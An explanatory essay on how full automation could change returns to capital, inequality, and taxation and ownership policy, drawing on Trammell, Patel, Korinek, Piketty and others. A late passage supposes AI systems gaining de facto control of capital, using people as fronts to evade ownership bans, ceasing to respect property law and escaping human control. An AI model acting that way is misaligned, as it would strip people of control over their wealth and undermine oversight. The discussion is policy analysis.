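Robots also need sites, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek examine how a fixed factor such as land affects an automated economy. They first assume a Cobb-Douglas production function in which land always receives 5 percent of income. Under that assumption, full automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent.

Land makes the return on machines fall in this case, but very slowly. Ten times as much capital lowers the gross return by about 11 percent, and halving the return takes a millionfold increase. If machines start out earning 20 percent gross and savers need 14 percent to keep investing, the capital stock can grow more than a thousandfold before investment stops, even without better technology. With steady technical progress, capital keeps growing and its return settles at a level that depends on savers' patience.

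The outcome is very different if land is a gross complement to machines. Suppose land again starts with 5 percent of income, but the elasticity between land and machines is 0.5. After a tenfold increase in capital, landowners receive 34 percent of income. After a hundredfold increase, they receive 84 percent, and each machine earns less than 3 percent of what it earned at the start. Total output can never exceed 20 times its initial level. Landowners would collect nearly all income, and the owners of machines would suffer the euthanasia Keynes had in mind.

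Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. They cite estimates that less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, with no clear upward trend, and that humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the income share is much higher if it includes urban land. Rognlie's housing results are also roughly consistent with land being a complement, because land became scarcer and its owners received a larger share of total income.

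But housing may be a poor guide to robot factories. People pay for city land to be near other people, but a factory without workers could be built wherever there is power. So it will probably be a long time before land holds down the return on machines. Trammell and Patel themselves presume that resource owners' share would rise to 100 percent in the very long run, once solar panels and robot factories had filled the world.

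### While some tasks still need people

Returns can also rise before full automation. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues model the years to 2030. They assume that AI takes over cognitive work but not physical work, and that different tasks are gross complements. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, to which they attach no probability, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent of income, and the net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent.

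The return rises because automation suddenly moves tasks from people to machines, and the economy can't build the extra machines at once. Korinek and colleagues show that, approximately,

0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the rental rate of capital = gain in productivity

with all three in percent and the weights equal to the initial income shares. For a given gain in productivity, each extra percent on the rental rate costs workers two-thirds of a percent in wages. If savers supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, the rental rate doesn't rise and the whole productivity gain goes into wages. That is the standard long-run result. Over a few years capital responds more slowly, and its owners earn extra while it is scarce.

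The size of the response matters a great deal. The figures below are for the extreme scenario in 2030, and the middle row uses the paper's main assumption.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in the rental rate | Net return | Average wage, compared with no AI | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% | −9% | 41% |
| 3% | 8.3% | +10% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 6.5% | +30% | 49% |

In the last row, the return is no higher than it would have been without AI, and the average wage is up by almost a third. Labor's share still drops by 11 percentage points because the capital stock is 82 percent larger.

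Under the main assumption, pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs ends up 34 percent higher. Total labor income barely changes, and capital income is 81 percent higher.

The 8.3 percent return may be too low. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, so lenders would want more interest in a fast-growing economy. The model leaves this out, and Korinek and colleagues say including it could raise the return substantially. Labor's share also may not settle at 45 percent. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share eventually approaches 100 percent even when tasks are gross complements, because machines keep taking over more of them.

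The long-run result that favors workers also depends on some tasks still needing people. Because of those tasks, additional capital earns less, so enough investment can bring the return back to normal. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the return stays at *A* however much people invest, and the extra income never passes to wages.

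## Would today's AI owners stay rich for good?

If the return on capital never falls, owners as a group stay rich, but one set of owners can still replace another. The best-known argument that the same families stay rich is Piketty's, which compares the net return *r* with the growth rate *g*.

In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, Piketty (2016) wrote that a return on capital (*r*) above the economy's growth rate (*g*) is "certainly not a problem in itself". Many readers had taken him to mean that the rich pull away from everyone else whenever *r* is above *g*. But *r* is above *g* even in standard models where every family owns the same amount. To keep pace with the economy, a family has to reinvest only the fraction *g/r* of its income from capital. With a 5 percent return and 1 percent growth, that is a fifth, and the family can spend the rest every year.

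A fortune outgrows the economy only if the reinvested part of its return is greater than the economy's growth rate, *g*. Suppose the return is 5 percent, the owner reinvests 80 percent of it, and the economy grows at 2 percent. The fortune then grows at 4 percent and doubles relative to the economy in about 35 years. If the owner reinvests only 30 percent, the fortune still grows, but at 1.5 percent, which is slower than the economy.

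Few families reinvest that much for that long. Mankiw (2015) argued in *Yes, r > g. So What?* that spending, taxes and the division of estates among heirs all reduce fortunes. If two heirs split a fortune every 35 years, each heir's portion shrinks by an average of 2 percent a year, which cancels the lead in the example.

Piketty himself claims that a wider gap between *r* and *g* makes a society more unequal. Luck, family size and spending habits keep moving families up and down, and a wider gap lets those who get ahead stay ahead for longer. In his simulations, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 3 raises the top 1 percent's share of wealth from 20–30 percent, roughly the level in America or Europe today, to 50–60 percent, the level in Europe before the First World War.

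### When nearly all income comes from capital

The economist Lance Taylor showed in *The Triumph of the Rentier?* that r > g is close to a fact of bookkeeping. If *u* is yearly output per unit of capital, *π* the gross capital share, *s* the fraction of output that people save and *δ* the depreciation rate, then

r = πu − δ

g = su − δ

as long as output and capital grow together. So *r* is above *g* whenever the capital share is larger than the saving rate. With a capital share of 40 percent, a country would have to save 40 percent of its output to close the gap, and few ever have. Under full automation the capital share approaches 100 percent, and r > g then holds unless people save everything they earn.

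Ignoring depreciation, the automated economy grows at the average saving rate times *r*, and each fortune grows at its owner's saving rate times its owner's return. An owner's share of all capital therefore rises only if that owner saves a larger share of income or earns a higher return than other owners do, so we can't use the inequality to predict which owners will pull ahead.

Suppose the return is 30 percent a year and the average owner saves 80 percent of it, so the economy grows at 24 percent. The fortune of an owner who saves 90 percent grows at 27 percent, and with continuous compounding that owner's share of total wealth doubles in about 23 years. At a 5 percent return, the same difference in saving would take 139 years to double it. If all owners save the same fraction and earn the same return, their shares stay where they were when wages stopped mattering.

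Wages keep shares of capital from becoming fixed today, because a nurse who owns nothing can still save out of her pay. Taylor's comparison of Piketty, Keynes and the Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti shows how much this saving matters. In Pasinetti's model, capitalists live off capital and save a lot, while workers save less, but from wages as well as profits. The two groups' saving usually balances, so both own some of the capital.

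Taylor added Keynes's point that extra saving can cause unemployment. When capitalists own more, the country saves more, workers lose jobs and bargaining power, and profits take a larger share of income. If the profit share responds mildly, capitalists and workers still end up in balance. If it responds strongly, the balance is unstable, and capitalists can end up with nearly all the capital or none. Taylor concluded that the euthanasia, the persistence and the triumph of the rentier were all possible.

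If capital receives all income and there are no taxes, Taylor's equations imply that the class with the higher saving rate eventually owns everything, because workers have no wages to save.

### Who would start ahead, and who would stay there

Trammell and Patel argue that this regime would start from a very unequal position. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

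People in the poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that cheap houses would be of much use in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved and earned alike from then on. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect the rich to go on saving more and earning more. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only founders, early employees and large investors can buy in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to software, designs and other assets that small investors can't easily value.

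Trammell has since become less worried about this. In the 2026 interview on Patel's podcast, he said that ordinary investors can already buy shares in most of the economy, and that he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. That seems right, but it helps only people with savings to invest.

Trusts would make the owners' lead last longer, because they can pass wealth to descendants while limiting how quickly it is spent. American charitable foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning 30 percent. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they had at the start.

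### A race to save

People who believed all this would try to get rich before it happened. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modeled this behavior. In the model, AI replaces all workers on an unknown date, and each household then gets control of AI labor according to its wealth on that day. The total amount of AI labor is fixed, so one household can gain only at another's expense.

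The results depend on when households expect AI to arrive. Maresca used dates from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Interest rate in the first year | AI labor shared equally | AI labor in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| One-year loans, Cotra's dates | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| One-year loans, Metaculus dates | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Thirty-year loans, Cotra's dates | 7.21% | 12.22% |
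| Thirty-year loans, Metaculus dates | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Interest rates rise even though everyone is saving heavily. Only capital counts toward a household's claim on AI labor, so people who lend money instead of buying machines want compensation for the claim they give up. The return on each additional machine also falls. Because the households are identical and all save more by the same amount, none gets ahead of the others, and all of them consume less.

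Maresca's households start out saving around 80 percent of output, which he admits is extreme. His model also can't show whether the rich would win a race to build up wealth before full automation, since it contains no rich households. There is little sign that such a race is under way. The ten-year real yield was just under 3 percent in December 2026, far below Maresca's figures, so investors either don't expect full automation soon or don't think their wealth when it arrives will matter so much.

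### New fortunes and new owners

European landowners had most of the wealth and much of the political power when the Industrial Revolution began, and the new industries needed enormous investment. Industrialists still overtook them over the next century or two. Landowners continued to collect rent, but most of the growth was in factories, railways and other capital that the old families often didn't own.

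Newcomers could also displace the owners of today's chips and AI companies. Suppose they capture a tenth of the growth that would otherwise have gone to existing owners. The old owners' share would take almost 350 years to halve if the economy grew at 2 percent a year, but 29 years if it grew at 24 percent. Fast growth therefore speeds up displacement as well as concentration, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

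So far, the evidence on inheritance favors the view that new fortunes displace old ones. Edward Wolff and Maury Gittleman estimated that inherited wealth fell from 29 to 19 percent of American household wealth between 1989 and 2007. Patel argues that the Rockefellers don't own everything because, before index funds, heirs could hardly buy a slice of the whole economy and had to guess which industries would grow. Trammell adds that heirs squandered fortunes and foundations spent them. Index funds and long-lived trusts now make these problems easier to avoid, so past turnover may be a poor guide to the future.

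Trammell and Patel also reply that new fortunes today often go to founders who started with little, but if AI systems found the companies, whoever owns those systems will also own what they create. This argument holds only if the systems act for their owners.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on their essay, thinks people's share of capital would fall to roughly zero. He expects new kinds of capital to appear faster than people can understand them, and AI systems to know far more than people do about what is worth buying. Even if people kept legal title to their capital, they might have no more control over it than a small shareholder has over a company's managers.

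AI systems could legally come to own half of all capital. Suppose they started with 1 percent, earned 30 percent a year and spent none of it, while people earned the same return and saved 80 percent of it. The AI systems would reach half in about 77 years. This extends Trammell and Patel's argument about patient families to AI systems, which would be more patient than any family.

A government could refuse to let AI systems own property. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks in *Dos Capital* that such a ban would make it hard for them to do business, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that an AI could use people as fronts. A ban would still slow AI systems' acquisition of wealth. Human owners would be safest if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, because the systems' superior knowledge would then benefit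 the owners too.

Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he finds the assumptions absurd. He sees no reason why AI systems far more capable than people would keep respecting human property law. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks it more realistic that such systems would escape human control, and expects ideas about property to change considerably if they don't. Governments have often confiscated the property of rich people who had lost political power.

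Trammell and Patel argue that people no longer needed for production could still insist on a say in government, since AI may give many people the ability to do great damage. Kulveit answers that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a government facing such threats would have good reason to restrict its population. His answer is convincing. Elections, courts and armies are a better safeguard than threats of violence, but only while people staff them. The property objection is therefore stronger against claims that last for centuries than it is for the next few decades.

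### Taxing the owners

Governments could deliberately end the owners' position through taxes. In the example with a 30 percent return, an 11 percent tax on the income of the owner who saves 90 percent would stop that owner's share from rising, if nobody changed their saving habits. Piketty suggests a similar rule for wealth taxes. If the largest fortunes grow at 6 or 7 percent a year and average wealth grows at 1 or 2 percent, a yearly tax of about 5 percent on the largest fortunes would keep the gap from widening.

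But people do change their habits, and Albrecht argues that this makes capital taxes bad for workers as long as labor still matters. Suppose savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax. With a 20 percent tax on the net return, machines must earn 5 percent before tax. Investors let the capital stock shrink until machines earn that much, so workers have fewer machines and lower pay.

Workers can lose more in wages than this tax raises. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where capital receives a third of income and loses 5 percent of its value a year, the tax eventually shrinks the capital stock by 15 percent and wages by 5 percent. It raises 3.2 percent of the original output, while workers lose 3.4 percent, so they would be slightly worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

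Albrecht points out that worldwide coordination doesn't solve this, because savers can respond by spending their money instead of moving it abroad. But the result assumes that, in the long run, savers will supply any amount of capital at 4 percent and none below it. In the first years after a tax, most of the machines already exist, so their owners bear much of the cost.

The argument also loses its force if machines become perfect substitutes for workers, because the wage then no longer depends on how much capital there is. The tax's drawback is then slower growth. If it cut average saving from 80 to 70 percent in the example, the economy would be 67 times its starting size after 20 years instead of 122 times, and a country that rich could afford the loss.

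Collecting the tax is the harder problem. Factories stay near skilled workers today, but robot factories could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel imagine two countries with equal capital. One raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as its rival in about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes a year at most. A successful tax haven might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

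Other taxes avoid some of these problems:

- **Inheritance.** Piketty and his co-author Emmanuel Saez calculate that the best rate may be 50 to 60 percent, or higher for the largest estates. Trammell and Patel like this tax because about half of what people leave behind is money they happened not to spend before dying, so taxing it discourages less saving. Mowshowitz objects that the very rich may stop dying. Piketty notes another weakness, which is that nobody knows at the time what an inheritance will turn out to be worth. A Paris apartment worth €100,000 in 1975 could be worth millions by 2015, and a stake in an AI company is even harder to value. He therefore wants yearly taxes as well.
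- **Consumption.** A constant tax on spending doesn't penalize saving, and the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood give it the main role while wages are declining. But it barely touches an owner who reinvests nearly everything, and Piketty asks whether a billionaire's political donations would count as consumption.
- **Land.** Owners can't move land abroad or produce less of it in response to a tax. The revenue can't exceed what land earns, however, and that is a small part of income for now.

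### Sharing the ownership

Growiec and colleagues compare these taxes with giving everyone a share of the capital, which they call universal basic capital. In their model, AI software becomes abundant because anyone with the hardware can run another copy, while chips and robots stay scarce and all income eventually goes to their owners. A tax on the use of AI models therefore raises less and less. This result assumes that software earns roughly what it contributes, but a company with a model nobody could match might keep charging far more.

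They find that taxing hardware and paying everyone a basic income would reduce income inequality but leave ownership as concentrated as before. Owners would then have the means and the motive to lobby for smaller payments. Alex Imas similarly worried in the interview with Patel that people who live on a government check depend on whoever is in power. Universal basic capital changes who owns the machines, which is why Growiec and colleagues think it is the most promising policy. But ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell or accumulate their shares.

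But a ban on sales isn't enough to preserve a public fund's share of capital. If the fund owns half of all capital, earns 30 percent a year and pays out all of it, while private owners reinvest 80 percent of their income, its share falls to about 8 percent after ten years. To keep its half, the fund has to reinvest as much as private owners do or keep receiving new shares. If it holds company stock, the companies do part of this reinvesting before they pay dividends, but new companies would still reduce the fund's share.

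The fund also has to own the right companies. Patel asked what would happen if a government gave everyone shares in Anthropic, but an unknown robotics company then took over the market. Trammell proposed raising the money through a broad tax and buying shares on the market. This avoids seizing one famous company, but the fund still has to decide what to buy. The safest choice would be a broad index that adds new firms as they appear.

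One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe also deals with mobile capital. It bases each large company's contribution to the fund on its sales in the country, so moving its robots abroad wouldn't reduce the contribution as long as it kept selling to the same customers.
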